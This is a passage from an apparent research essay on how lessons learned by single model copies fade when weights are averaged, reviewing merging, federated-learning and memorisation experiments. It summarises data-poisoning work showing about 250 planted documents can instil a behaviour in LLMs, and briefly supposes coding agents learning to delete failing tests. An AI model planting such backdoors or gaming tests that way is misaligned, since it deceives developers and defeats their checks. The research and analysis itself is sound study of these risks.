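| Instruction-tuned, 1 billion | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Instruction-tuned, 64 billion | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

Without instruction tuning, the small model lost most of its performance by the time eight copies were merged, and the large one lost a third. With instruction tuning, the scores fell at first and then levelled off or rose a little. Some of the rise may come from the choice of tasks, since the smaller merges used random selections of tasks and the merge of eight used all of them.

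Yadav and colleagues suggest that better base models keep different skills more separate in their weights. But an instruction-tuned model can probably already do much of what the fine-tuning teaches, in which case its score would stay high even if averaging removed most of each update. The scores include the base model's own ability, so they can't be used to tell which explanation is right. A deployed model is more like the instruction-tuned versions, so a developer who tracked only its average score might not notice that one copy's unusual lesson had been lost.

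Measuring loss instead of accuracy avoids the sudden switches of the two-answer example. *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) fits cross-entropy loss with a formula in which loss falls towards a floor as more models are merged. The floor is lower for larger models. The gains fall off roughly as one over the number of models merged, so most of them come early. The results also vary less between selections of models as the number grows, which is what one would expect if each model's peculiarities had less and less influence on the average. But the formula describes overall loss, which could improve while a lesson from a single model disappears.

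Tests on public fine-tuned models by Hitit and colleagues show that dilution can also be useful. On general benchmarks, the fine-tuned versions scored 1.1 points below their base models on average, and only a quarter scored higher. Merging versions with task arithmetic, which works much like averaging in this setting, matched the base model's score with two versions and beat it by 0.5 points with four and 1.0 with twelve. Fine-tuning had probably made each version worse at some things its developers weren't training it for, and merging weakened these changes. It presumably weakened each version's special skills as well.

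### Why multiplying by the number of copies is not enough

Multiplying the average of 100 copies' updates by 100 gives the sum of those updates. This restores to full size a lesson that only one copy learned, along with every other change the copies made.

To see what this does to the answers, return to the copy that added 6 to z on a question where the base model preferred B by 2. Suppose now that every other copy's update also moves z by about 0.5 at random, up or down. In the plain average, the lesson adds 0.06 and the other 99 copies together contribute about 0.05 in either direction. Neither matters much to a base model with a preference of 2 logits. Multiplying by the number of copies makes both large enough to change answers:

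| | Average of 100 | Sum of 100 | Sum of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson's effect on z | +0.06 | +6 | +6 |
| Typical effect of the other copies | ±0.05 | ±5 | ±50 |
| Chance that the model now prefers A | practically none | 79% | 53% |
| Chance of reversing an unrelated preference of 3 logits | practically none | 27% | 48% |

The last row applies to questions that no copy was trying to change. Summing the updates from 100 copies usually restores the lesson, but it also reverses about a quarter of the base model's fairly confident preferences. With 10,000 copies, the answers to both kinds of question are close to random. A smaller multiplier doesn't solve the problem. Multiplying the average of 100 copies by 40 would reduce the reversals to about 7%, but the model would prefer A only 58% of the time.

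With 1,000 copies and a mean cosine of 0.01, multiplying the average by 1,000 also makes the shared component 100 times as long as any single copy's entire update, which is far too long for small-step approximations to be reliable.

In experiments, too, a single multiplier helps less as more models are merged. With 8 image tasks, the smaller classifier's accuracy was 66.5% with a plain average and 70.8% with a tuned multiplier. With 20 tasks, the tuned version scored 60.6%, slightly worse than the plain average at 61.1%. The larger classifier still gained 2.5 points from tuning at 20 tasks, about half as much as at 8. For the three reinforcement-learned agents, Yuan and colleagues tried several multipliers up to 1 for task arithmetic, and the best still scored 6.5 points lower than RAM on the 12 main measures. A multiplier of 1 would have kept each unique change at full size, as RAM does,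 but it would also have summed the changes to shared weights instead of averaging them.

Enlarging the weaker parts of a merged update can do even more harm when the models have little in common. Hitit and colleagues tested Iso-C, which equalises the strength of the merged update's directions in each layer, as Horoi and colleagues did for DiLoCo. Iso-C moved the merged models much further from their base weights than task arithmetic did. On average, they scored 0.5 points below the base model when two versions were merged and 5.4 points below when twelve were merged. The weak directions presumably contained some useful lessons, but Iso-C enlarged noise along with them. RAM at least enlarges only the changes that a single agent made, but to identify those changes, the server needs the separate updates before they are averaged.

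## Do lessons that many copies share survive better than lessons of one copy?

Two research groups taught a lesson to some models and withheld it from others, so they could easily tell which changes only one model had made. They then averaged the models and tested what was left. In both experiments, lessons that all the models had learned survived almost intact, while lessons that only one had learned mostly disappeared from the averaged model's answers.

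### Planted shortcuts in language models

In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) trained copies of BERT, an early language model, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. In about a sixth of the reviews, they inserted made-up marker words and set the label by a rule, such as which of two markers came first. Such a rule is a shortcut because a model can follow it without understanding the review. They trained each model until it got more than 95% of its shortcut reviews right, and it learned the real task from the remaining reviews.

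When Zaman and colleagues averaged two models with different shortcuts, the average did as well as the originals on ordinary reviews but lost both shortcuts. In another test, each model learned one shared shortcut and one of its own. The average kept the shared shortcut, with a small drop in accuracy, and lost the other two. An average of six models, each with its own shortcut, scored close to chance on the shortcut reviews and slightly better than the individual models on ordinary ones.

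A single model trained on all six sets of reviews learned most of the shortcuts, so one network had room for most of them. Training on the pooled reviews would have kept many shortcuts that averaging lost.

Their experiment on social bias is less clear-cut. They built two sets of tweets, one in which 80% of the positive examples came from men and one in which 80% came from young authors. They trained a model on each set and averaged the two models, with weights chosen to keep bias low. This reduced the difference in predictions between age groups by 66% and between the sexes by 61%. But training one model on both sets also reduced the age difference by 46% and the sex difference by 73%, because each set was balanced on the attribute that was skewed in the other. Much of the improvement may therefore not have required averaging.

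### Memorised news articles

Shortcut accuracy can drop suddenly, so a graded measure better shows how much of a lesson is left. Zaman and colleagues fine-tuned four copies of GPT-2, a small language model, on 3,000 passages of news text each. All four copies received the same 1,000 passages, and the rest were drawn at random separately for each copy. They measured memorisation with a ratio comparing the fine-tuned model's loss on a passage with the original model's. This ratio fell from 1 before fine-tuning to about 0.22 after ten passes through the data.

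Because the ratio comes from a difference in loss, its logarithm roughly measures how much of the memorisation is left. The table gives this as a share of what a single fine-tuned copy had memorised. The last column is for one model trained on all the copies' data together.

| Copies averaged | Passages one copy saw | 1/N | Passages all copies saw | One copy's passages, pooled training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
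| 2 | 47% | 50% | 96% | 85% |
| 3 | 28% | 33% | 94% | 75% |
| 4 | 18% | 25% | 94% | 68% |

Averaging N copies reduced what only one copy had memorised by slightly more than a factor of N, as expected from dilution, but barely changed how well the common passages were memorised. Zaman and colleagues write that the common passages are memorised better as more models join, but their figures for this experiment show a slight decline. With four copies, pooled training kept almost four times as much of one copy's passages as averaging did.

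The small shortfall below 1/N probably comes from side effects of the other copies' training. Zaman and colleagues repeated the experiment with three copies and different amounts of training, and the same calculation gives:

| Passes through the data | Ratio on passages that only another copy saw | One copy's passages, share kept | Common passages, share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.03 | 41% | 100% |
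| 10 | 1.5 | 28% | 94% |
| 15 | 2.3 | 20% | 90% |
| 20 | 3.3 | 15% | 87% |

After five passes, the copies were about as good as the original model on each other's passages, and the averaged model kept somewhat more than a third of what each had memorised. After 20 passes, the copies were much worse on passages they hadn't seen, and the averaged model kept less than half of what dilution alone would leave. The copies had overfitted, which made them worse at unfamiliar text in general, but they hadn't learned anything that contradicted each other's passages. So dilution accounts for most of the loss, and overfitting adds to it when the copies train for a long time.

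### Colour and noise cues in image models

Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of Task-Specific Knowledge in Model Merging-Based Continual Learning*, ran a similar test on images. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, until it reached 61.3% accuracy. They then trained copies of it on the same photographs with a small patch added to half of them. One copy's patch was a colour that gave away the class, and another's was a pattern of black and white noise in the opposite corner. Each copy scored above 98.5% when every test image carried the patch that copy was trained with.

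Hess and colleagues mixed pairs of models in different proportions. These are the accuracies on images with the colour cue, for copies trained separately from the same starting weights:

| Weight on the first colour model | Rest from a noise model | Rest from a second colour model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.6% | 98.5% |
| 90% | 96.3% | 98.3% |
| 80% | 90.3% | 97.7% |
| 70% | 79.0% | 97.2% |
| 60% | 69.6% | 96.9% |
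| 50% | 65.0% | 96.7% |
| 30% | 61.6% | 97.2% |

An equal mixture of the colour and noise models scored 65.0% on images with the colour cue and 60.9% on images with no cue, so the cue barely helped any more. The benefit of the noise cue disappeared even more abruptly. On images with that cue, a mixture with 90% of the noise model scored 92.8% and one with 70% scored 65.5%, while one with 40% did no better with the cue than without it. Accuracy on plain photographs, which both models could already classify, hardly changed.

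### Why the sudden loss does not settle the cause

Dilution alone could produce such a sudden loss. As in the two-answer example, the model's answer to a photograph switches at a single point as the cue weakens. If most photographs reached that point as the cue fell from 90% to 50% of its full strength, accuracy would collapse.

Hess and colleagues instead attribute the loss to interference between the two models' adaptations. Their curves also fit this explanation, because every step from the colour model towards the noise model shrinks the colour update and enlarges the noise update. Mixing the colour model with the classifier it started from would separate the two effects, since this shrinks the colour update without adding a second one. If accuracy fell along the same curve, dilution alone would explain the loss.

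Zaman and colleagues ran a seemingly similar test, mixing a shortcut model with one whose weights they had shifted at random. But the random shift also destroyed that model's ability to do the real task, so it added a lot of interference. The test on reinforcement-learned agents described earlier is better evidence that dilution can be sufficient, because cutting one agent's unique changes to a third sharply reduced its performance even though no other agent's changes were present.

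### Training in sequence

Hess and colleagues also trained one model on the colour cue and then on the noise cue. An equal average of the model before and after the second stage scored 79.7% on images with the colour cue, compared with 65.0% for an average of separately trained models.

Much of this advantage follows from how they set up the average. Let a be the update from the colour training and b the update from the noise training that followed. The two models are then w + a and w + a + b, where w stands for the starting weights, and their average is

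w + a + b/2

The colour update keeps its full size because both models contain it. Accuracy still fell because the noise training had overwritten much of the colour lesson. The model scored only 65.0% with the colour cue at the end of the second stage. Halving the noise update, b, undid part of that damage.

This doesn't explain everything, because the noise lesson shrinks equally in both set-ups but survived better when the models were trained in sequence. With 70% of the weight on the noise model, accuracy with the noise cue was 73.6% for models trained in sequence and 65.5% for models trained separately. Copies that work at the same time can't train in sequence within a round, so the figures for separate training are the better guide to a single merge of a fleet.

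### The same idea for single training examples

An older hypothesis applies the same reasoning to individual training examples. Chatterjee (2020) proposed it in *Coherent Gradients* to explain why networks that can memorise random labels still learn general patterns from real data. The shared part of the examples' gradients adds up, as it does for copies' updates, so the network's weights change most in directions that help many examples. Chatterjee argues that patterns learned this way generalise because they do not depend on any one example.

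To test this, Chatterjee shuffled some of the labels in a set of handwritten digits. As predicted, the network learned the correct labels faster than the wrong ones, but after about 170 passes through the data it had learned every wrong label too. It could still learn a lesson that only one example supported, because training kept returning to that example until the network had learned its label. A single merge has no such repetition, so it gives a weakened lesson no further chance to be learned.

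In a second experiment, Chatterjee combined the gradients of 100 examples at a time, but first clipped the few most extreme values at both ends for each weight. When he clipped at least two values at each end, training accuracy no longer rose above the proportion of correct labels, so the network had largely stopped memorising the wrong ones. Like the AND-mask, this rule would presumably also suppress a correct label on an unusual example.

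*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) later applied the idea to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The paper reports how many examples, including itself, each example helps during a training step. With 50,000 examples, this number was about 20 while a common type of image network was learning, and it peaked at about 40. If the gradients are equally long, a value of 20 implies a mean cosine between different examples' gradients of 19/49,999, or about 0.0004. Yet the shared component would make up 95% of the averaged gradient's squared length.

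Results for another network, AlexNet, fit the hypothesis less well. When Chatterjee and Zielinski replaced the photographs with random pixels, the gradients should have had little in common, but they became surprisingly similar late in training. They respond that a single figure for the whole network hides differences between layers. In the first few layers, the gradients were much less similar for random pixels than for photographs, while in the later layers the similarity was comparable. Their explanation is plausible, but they arrived at it after seeing the result, and one of them had proposed the hypothesis.

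*Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes an earlier conclusion that the connection between similar gradients and generalisation "is complicated". It also reports that a small set of difficult examples strongly influences the overall gradient once the network classifies the ordinary ones correctly. Shared lessons therefore have the greatest advantage while the model is still learning them.

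### Wrong labels in averaged reward models

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) studied whether averaging weights removes memorised mistakes from reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. They swapped the labels on 25% of the comparisons between summaries, so that the worse summary counted as the better one. They then trained pairs of reward models on the same comparisons in different orders. Averaging the two models' weights gave agreement with the swapped labels a few percentage points less often than averaging their predictions did. On all other data, the two methods differed by about a point or less.

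Their explanation uses a simplified network with two layers, where the first layer has to detect a feature and the second has to use it. Let p be the share of training runs that learn the feature. Averaging predictions gives the feature a weight of p. Averaging the weights scales down both layers, so the detector has strength p and its use has strength p, which gives

p × p = p²

If one run in ten learns a feature, that feature keeps a tenth of its influence when the runs' predictions are averaged, but only a hundredth when their weights are averaged. Ramé and colleagues expect that in a network with L layers, a feature learned by a fraction p of the runs keeps p^L of its influence after weight averaging.

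The factor is p squared only if the copy has to learn both parts from scratch. If the base model already detects the feature and the copy only learns how to use it, one layer changes and the factor is p again. A new lesson that requires changes in several layers could therefore be weakened by more than the factor of N in the simple calculation. This could also help explain the steep curves for the colour and noise cues, since halving both the detection of a patch and its use leaves a quarter of the effect.

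The measured effect was much smaller than this theory might suggest. Both kinds of average agreed with the swapped labels roughly 45% to 49% of the time. A model that had memorised none of those labels would have agreed with them about 23% of the time, judging by its 77% accuracy on new comparisons. Most of what the models had memorised therefore survived the averaging of two runs. This is less surprising given that both runs had seen the same wrong labels, just as all the GPT-2 copies had seen the common news passages. Ramé and colleagues suggest that the runs memorised the labels in different ways, but the small drop implies that they also had a lot in common.

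### What counts as shared

Copies can receive the same data, learn the same behaviour or make the same weight changes. Only the last guarantees that a lesson survives averaging. Two copies may learn the same behaviour through different weight changes.

A small network shows what happens then. Suppose it has two routes from input to output, each with two weights that the network multiplies together, and its output is the sum of the two products. All four weights start at 0 and the correct output is 1. What the average of two copies outputs depends on the routes they used:

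| What the two copies learned | Output of the average |
|---|---|
| Both learned the lesson by the same route | 1 |
| Both learned it, by different routes | 0.5 |
| Only one learned it | 0.25 |

When the copies use different routes, all four weights end up at 0.5, and each route contributes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With N copies that all use different routes, the output is 1/N, even though every copy learned the lesson. (If each route had only one weight, the contributions would add up to 1 and nothing would be lost.)

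The experiment by Hess and colleagues suggests that copies with the same starting weights learn through mostly the same weight changes, at least for a simple cue. An equal mixture of two colour models scored 96.7%, about 1.8 points below the originals, and they attribute this dip to the models having learned the cue through somewhat different weights. A colour model mixed with a noise model scored about the same when the colour model had slightly more than 90% of the weight, so mixing the two colour models weakened the shared lesson roughly as much as diluting it by 10%. In a variant where the two models learned the colour cue from different photographs, accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 90.2%.

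Zaman and colleagues found a clearer case of models reaching the same answers in different ways. They trained one model to rely on a marker word wherever it appeared and another to rely on it only when a second marker was also present. Both models were right about reviews that contained both markers, so a test on those reviews alone would suggest that they had learned the same thing. Yet mixing the two models' weights lowered accuracy, and Zaman and colleagues conclude that one skill replaced the other instead of the two combining.

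Zaman and colleagues used Fisher information, which measures how strongly a model's answers to a set of inputs depend on each weight, to find out which weights carried each skill. They compared two pairs of models on a scale where 0 means that the models rely on entirely different weights and 1 means that they rely on the same weights to the same degree. The overlap was 0.81 and 0.77 for the real task, which both models in a pair had learned, and 0.69 and 0.68 for their separate shortcuts. They take this as evidence that distinct sets of weights handle unshared knowledge. But with an overlap of almost 0.7, the sets are far from distinct. The measure also ignores whether training raised or lowered a weight, so two models could overlap completely and still have learned opposite things.

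None of these measures depends on whether a lesson is correct. Two of the BERT models shared a shortcut that the experimenters had planted, and it survived averaging just as their real skill at judging reviews did. The same applies to flaws in data that all copies learn from. Montti, a journalist, quotes *WARM* as acknowledging that its method does not remove all "spurious correlations or biases inherent in the preference data". If most coding agents in a fleet learn to delete failing tests because that is the quickest way to finish a task, and their weights change in similar ways, averaging will preserve the habit at nearly full strength.

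## How often must a rare lesson recur to be learned?

In a one-off merge, a lesson is averaged in only once. If the copies keep training from the merged model and the server keeps averaging, the lesson can be added again. For example, if a lesson was averaged in at a thousandth of its strength, the merged model may still mishandle the case it came from. The next copy that meets the case will then make the same mistake, learn from it and send the server another update containing the lesson. This repeats until the shared model handles the case correctly and the copies have nothing left to correct. Training on other work weakens the lesson in the meantime, so it has to recur often enough to make up for that loss and still add to what the model has learned.

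### A formula for gain and loss

Nobody has fitted the following formula to data, and it serves only as an illustration. Let s be the lesson's strength in the shared model, from 0 (absent) to 1 (as strong as in a copy that has fully learned it). In each round, k of the N copies meet the case and learn the lesson fully, so each returns a change of 1 − s. Averaging multiplies their total by 1/N, as in a single merge. The other copies' training removes a fraction δ of the strength the lesson already had:

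s_new = s + (k/N)(1 − s) − δs

The strength stops changing when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

s = (k/N) / (k/N + δ)

The table is for a lesson that one copy in 10,000 meets in each round. Its last column uses the earlier question on which the base model gave the wrong answer a 2-logit lead and the full lesson shifted the margin 6 logits toward the right answer.

| Loss per round (δ) | Strength it settles at | Rounds to get halfway there | Final probability of the right answer |
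|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.09 | 630 | 19% |
| 0.0001 | 0.50 | 3,500 | 73% |
| 0.00001 | 0.91 | 6,300 | 97% |

In the first row, the right answer never becomes the most likely one, however long the copies continue. That would require a strength above one third, which means k/N would have to be more than half of δ. In the last row, the right answer does become the most likely one, but only after 6,300 rounds. At Cursor's pace of one new model every five hours, that would take about three and a half years.

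If k copies per round teach the lesson and m copies train it away completely, the loss δ is m/N and the lesson's strength settles at k/(k + m), whatever the size of the fleet. In a fleet of 10,000, a δ of 0.001 corresponds to ten copies undoing the lesson for every one that teaches it. The single-weight example near the start had one copy on each side, so it stayed at 0.5 through any number of rounds. If no copies train against the lesson, it loses strength only through side effects of other training, and δ could be very small.

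A lesson that one copy meets once, and no copy ever meets again, enters at a strength of 0.0001 and only declines from there.

### How quickly new facts fade

The size of δ has to be measured, and the closest measurements come from ordinary training. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, took partly trained versions of OLMo, an open language model, and continued training them with 120 invented passages mixed in. Because the passages were invented (one described the fortieth government of Mars), their facts could not have been in the earlier training data. Forty passages appeared once, 40 appeared ten times at intervals of 100 steps, and 40 appeared in ten different wordings at the same intervals. Each appearance took up part of one sequence in a batch of 2,048.

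After each encounter with a fact, the model gave a higher probability to the words that completed it. The probability peaked within about 50 steps and then fell. Ten encounters built up a larger gain because each came before the gain from the previous one had faded. Identical repeats raised the probability more than rewordings did, but their gain faded faster, and the probabilities ended at a similar level.

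The fading was fast at first and then slow. In the 7-billion-weight model that had already trained on 500 billion tokens, facts learned from identical repeats lost about 25 percentage points of their gain each time the number of steps since the last encounter grew tenfold, and facts learned from reworded passages lost 21. No single δ describes this, because the loss per step falls from about 0.1% of the original gain at 100 steps to about 0.001% at 10,000 steps, if the trend continues that far.

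Chang and colleagues extended the trend to the point where none of the gain would remain, which comes after about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps, for identical repeats. They infer a "learnability threshold", meaning that a fact that recurs at longer intervals can never accumulate, however long training lasts. The simple formula has no such cutoff, because under it a little of each gain always remains. The threshold is a long extrapolation, since they followed the facts for only about 1,500 steps after the last encounter, and they caution that the true value probably varies between kinds of fact. They measured probabilities, not whether the model would state the fact when asked.

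A second comparison is relevant to fleet size because each training step averages the gradients of the sequences in its batch. With 128 sequences per batch instead of 2,048, each encounter raised the probability more, but the gain faded faster, by 31 points per tenfold increase instead of 25. The estimated threshold fell to 2.8 billion tokens, mostly because each step covered fewer tokens. Measured in steps, it fell only from 25,000 to 11,000. Averaging over more sequences therefore modestly protected what the model had learned. If one copy meets a lesson and the fleet grows sixteenfold, the gain per round falls sixteenfold, and a reduction in forgetting of this size would not make up for it.

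### Secret phrases in federated training

Privacy researchers have tested whether rare text survives federated averaging, hoping that the model will not learn it. Their method comes from *The Secret Sharer* (2018). An experimenter plants phrases with random content, called canaries, in the training data and then checks how strongly the trained model favours them.

In *Understanding Unintended Memorization in Federated Learning*, Thakkar, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2020) planted 90 five-word phrases, such as "gentle originally saml likewise notified", in Stack Overflow posts. They divided the posts among 392,000 users, with about 2,000 words each, and gave each phrase to between 4 and 103 users. They then tested a small recurrent network in two ways, giving it the first word of a phrase each time. To pass the easier test, it had to rate the planted phrase above 2 million random alternatives.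 To pass the harder one, it had to produce the phrase as its most likely continuation.

| Arrangement of the data | Training method | Phrases passing the easier test | Phrases passing the harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled across users | One batch at a time | 52–54 | 42–45 |
| Shuffled across users | Federated averaging | 65–69 | 56–58 |
| Grouped by real user | One batch at a time | 37–51 | 19–39 |
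| Grouped by real user | Federated averaging | 19–26 | 0–2 |

All the models predicted ordinary text about equally well. With shuffled data, averaging was associated with more memorisation of the phrases, so it did not suppress them by itself. Memorisation dropped sharply when averaging was used and the phrases were concentrated in a few users' data.

The formula suggests that this happens because a user whose posts contain a phrase 25 times still returns only one update, which cannot contain more than the complete phrase, while ten users who each have it two or three times in their posts return ten updates. One comparison in the experiment nearly isolates this effect. Some phrases appeared in a tenth of the posts of about 8 users and others in a hundredth of the posts of about 78 users, so each phrase occurred roughly 200 times. With federated averaging on real users' data, the network learned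 none of the ten concentrated phrases but at least one of the ten that were spread out. This held at all four round sizes that Thakkar and colleagues tried, though ten phrases per group is a small number.

They also varied how many users the server averaged in each round, from 500 to 5,000, always for 8,000 rounds. Each phrase appeared ten times as often with 5,000 users per round as with 500, yet the number of phrases passing the easier test rose only from 21 to 26. The formula predicts very little change. A phrase that one user in 5,000 holds appears in about one in ten rounds of 500 users, with a weight of 1/500, and about once in every round of 5,000 users, with a weight of 1/5,000. In both cases, this adds up to 1.6 complete updates over the whole run. For a phrase that one user in 50,000 holds, the total is only 0.16 updates.

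Longer training had a much larger effect. With 5,000 users per round and a cap on the length of each update, the network had learned no phrases after ten passes through the users' data and 11 after a hundred. With shuffled data, the numbers were 28 and 58. The network was also worse at ordinary text after ten passes, so not all of the difference is specific to rare phrases. Removing the cap raised the number learned after a hundred passes from 11 to 26.

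Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues repeated the test on a model for Google's phone keyboard in *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data* (2020). In each of 2,000 rounds, the server capped the length of each update from 20,000 phones, averaged the updates and added random noise to hide any one person's contribution. The experimenters added 189 simulated phones carrying 27 planted phrases, each phrase on 1, 4 or 16 phones. They report that the model did not memorise such phrases even after thousands of insertions.

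However, the server received much less from each phone than the number of insertions suggests. A phrase that filled all 200 sentences on one simulated phone would appear in training about 230,000 times. But those appearances reached the server as about 1,150 updates, each divided by 20,000, so over the whole run they added up to less than 6% of a single phone's update. (The server also used momentum, which enlarged this contribution and all the others.) A real user's phrase would be even less likely to be learned, because the simulated phones took part 10 to 100 times as often as real ones.

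Random phrases are also hard to learn because nothing else in the data helps the model learn them, whereas a real lesson, such as one about a faulty software library, would fit with much that the model already knows. The test results also depend on which phrase is chosen and on its surroundings. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) finds that a model may memorise a secret after very few repetitions if the secret is absent from the input, and that planting more secrets can greatly increase memorisation. *Exploring Cross-Client Memorization of Training Data* (2025) criticises the field's focus on planted phrases, even though in federated learning a prompt from one user's data may draw out text from another's.

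Both Google experiments used networks with about 1.3 million weights, so they are weak evidence of what a large language model could retain. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports that large models trained with federated learning can complete phrases from participants' data, though training only low-rank adapters reduces this.

### When a fixed number of examples is enough

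In some settings, the amount of other training data hardly affects how often a rare lesson must recur. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch on text that included planted documents teaching a narrow, unusual behaviour. About 250 of these documents were enough for models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

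The number of documents that teach a behaviour can matter more than their share of the training text, because training takes its steps in sequence. Suppose each planted document moves the model 1% of the remaining distance to the new behaviour. After 100 documents the behaviour is at 63% of its full strength, and after 250 it is at 92%, regardless of the total amount of text. Unrelated text between the documents does little to undo what they taught, so each document starts from roughly where the last one left off.

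The fading that Chang and colleagues measured is slow enough for this to work. In Souly and colleagues' largest run, a planted document appeared about once per billion tokens, a hundredth of the interval at which Chang and colleagues expect a repeated fact to disappear. By the Chang trend, making the gaps 20 times as long would reduce the gain by roughly a third. A larger model may recover some of that loss, since Chang and colleagues' 7-billion-weight model learned more from each encounter than their 1-billion-weight model. Souly and colleagues also found that the planted behaviour slowly weakened when they continued training without the documents, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed them in earlier.

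The result does not carry over to averaging more copies, where the required number of encounters grows with the size of the fleet. A longer training run adds steps between encounters without changing the size of each step, but averaging over more copies shrinks the update from every encounter. If one copy per round encounters a lesson and nothing is forgotten, the lesson needs about 690 encounters to reach half strength in a fleet of 1,000 copies and about 6,900 in a fleet of 10,000.

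One of Souly and colleagues' smaller experiments suggests that lessons arriving together may also have less effect than the same number spread over time. When the planted documents were packed more densely into each batch, the model needed more of them in total. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive training steps on the material, but leave this for further study. Under the simple formula, the timing makes almost no difference. A lesson reaches a strength of 0.1 if 100 of 1,000 copies learn it in the same round, and 0.095 if one copy learns it in each of 100 rounds. If their explanation is right, many copies learning the same lesson in one round would have less effect than the formula implies.

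### When thousands of repetitions are not enough

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found what looks like the opposite in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They mixed invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer, into ordinary web text. A model with 70 million weights learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of the text or less, and began to learn them steadily only above 30%. With 1.28 million biographies, the accuracy of a model with 410 million weights stayed near zero up to 30% and reached 80% at 40%.

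Longer training did not help below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the text, the smaller model was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing. Above a share of 40%, the number of steps needed to reach a given accuracy grew in inverse proportion to the share, much as the simple formula predicts. Below 40%, the number grew exponentially or faster as the share fell.

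The paper's explanation is that a small model can store only so much, and training uses that capacity where it lowers the overall loss most. Learning a biography that rarely appears lowers the loss less than learning another regularity of web text, so the model uses its capacity for the web text. This can happen even if the model has enough capacity for all the biographies. The minimum frequency for learning a fact falls quickly as models grow, because a large model has already captured the regularities that lower the loss more. In the paper's experiments, this frequency fell roughly with the 1.15th power of model size, so a model ten times as large could learn facts about 14 times as rare. Three families of public language models showed a similar pattern for facts about topics with few Wikipedia readers.

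Deleting facts at random could therefore increase the total learned. The 410-million-weight model had near-zero accuracy with the full set of biographies. When Gu and colleagues kept a quarter of them, so that each came up four times as often, accuracy rose to 23.5%. It reached 39.8% when they kept 56%, but fell to almost zero when they kept 62.5%. Adding condensed versions of real biographies also helped, because a shorter text lets the same fact recur more often in the same amount of data. If lessons from a fleet compete for limited capacity in the same way, a developer might teach the shared model more by repeating a selection of rare lessons than by including every one at a low frequency.

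### Merging repeatedly instead of once

Im, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Hoc Merging is Not Enough*, tested the benefit of extra rounds on merged language models directly. They trained copies of Llama-3.2-3B on separate tasks and compared a single merge at the end with repeated merges along the way, after each of which the copies continued from the merged model. The copies did the same amount of local training in both cases. The figures are normalised scores across the tasks:

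| Merging method | One merge | Repeated merges |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 0.706 | 0.857 |
| DARE | 0.807 | 0.914 |
| TIES-merging | 0.883 | 0.938 |
| ConsensusTA | 0.942 | 0.945 |

Task arithmetic gained most from repeated merging. ConsensusTA, which keeps changes that the tasks agree on, hardly gained, perhaps because a single merge already left it little to improve. Repeated merging can evidently provide some of the benefit of a more elaborate merging rule.

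Repeated rounds also make it possible to see which lessons the last merge damaged. Before each new merge, Im and colleagues compare the previous merged model's loss on a copy's task with that copy's loss after further training. A large gap means that the shared model still lacks much of what the copy knows (1 − s in the simple formula). Their method, METIS, weights each copy in proportion to e^(gap/λ), where λ sets how strongly the gaps count. In a fleet of 1,000 copies, one copy would get half of the total weight if its gap were 6.9λ larger than the others' and theirs were all equal.

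But every task took part in every round of these experiments, so some copy kept training on each lesson. In a deployed fleet, the copy that once encountered a rare fault may spend the next hundred rounds on other work. Its gap would then be measured on that work, and nothing would show that the lesson about the fault had faded.

### Why the counts disagree

The experiments give very different answers about how many repetitions are enough, partly because they changed different things:

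| Work | What changed | What stayed the same | Effect on rare material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thakkar and colleagues | Users averaged per round | Share of users with each phrase, number of rounds | Little change |
| Chang and colleagues | Steps since the last encounter | Number of encounters | Rapid fading, then slow |
| Souly and colleagues | Other training text and model size | Number of planted documents | Little change |
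| Gu and colleagues | Share of the text given to biographies | Model size, number of biographies | Sudden threshold |
| Im and colleagues | Number of merges | Amount of local training | Higher scores across tasks |

The sharpest conflict is that 250 planted documents were enough for a model to learn from, while 3,000 repetitions of a biography were not. Their shares of the training text differed too little to explain this. The planted documents made up about one part in 620,000 for the largest model, and a single biography about one part in 1.6 million, less than a threefold difference. The models differed far more in size, with 13 billion weights in the largest model given planted documents and 70 million in the one trained on biographies. If the trend that Gu and colleagues measured held over that range, the larger model could learn material about 400 times as rare. The planted documents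 also all taught one behaviour, while each biography had to compete with 319,999 others. A fixed number of examples seems to be enough when the model has spare capacity and nothing opposes the lesson.

That fairly well describes how a large deployed model would learn an isolated fact, except that the fact would reach the model through an average. None of these experiments added copies doing other work while keeping fixed the number that met the lesson. In the simple formula, if one copy meets the lesson per round and δ is 0.0001, increasing the total from 1,000 to 20,000 copies lowers the final strength from 0.91 to 0.33, the point at which the two-answer example switches to the wrong answer. If the number of copies that meet the lesson also grew twentyfold, the strength would stay at 0.91.

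## Can a different averaging rule keep rare but important lessons?

Suppose one copy in 20,000 learns not to run a command that deletes a customer's database, and another learns a new date format. Averaging gives both lessons the same weight if the two updates are equally large. The harm done to the customer affects the average only if the developer builds it into the loss, the reward or the weight the server gives each copy.

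### Building in the cost of a mistake

In the two-answer example, suppose both copies gave the right answer a probability of 12% before they learned it. The cross-entropy loss depends only on this probability, so it is 2.1 for both copies, and both gradients push the score z towards the right answer by 0.88.

A developer could multiply the loss on the database command by 100. If the server averages single gradients, this makes the command's contribution to the average 100 times as large. The multiplier makes little difference if the copies train for a long time before averaging, because a copy that trains until it is 99% sure of the right answer returns about the same update either way. The single-weight example near the start had the same problem.

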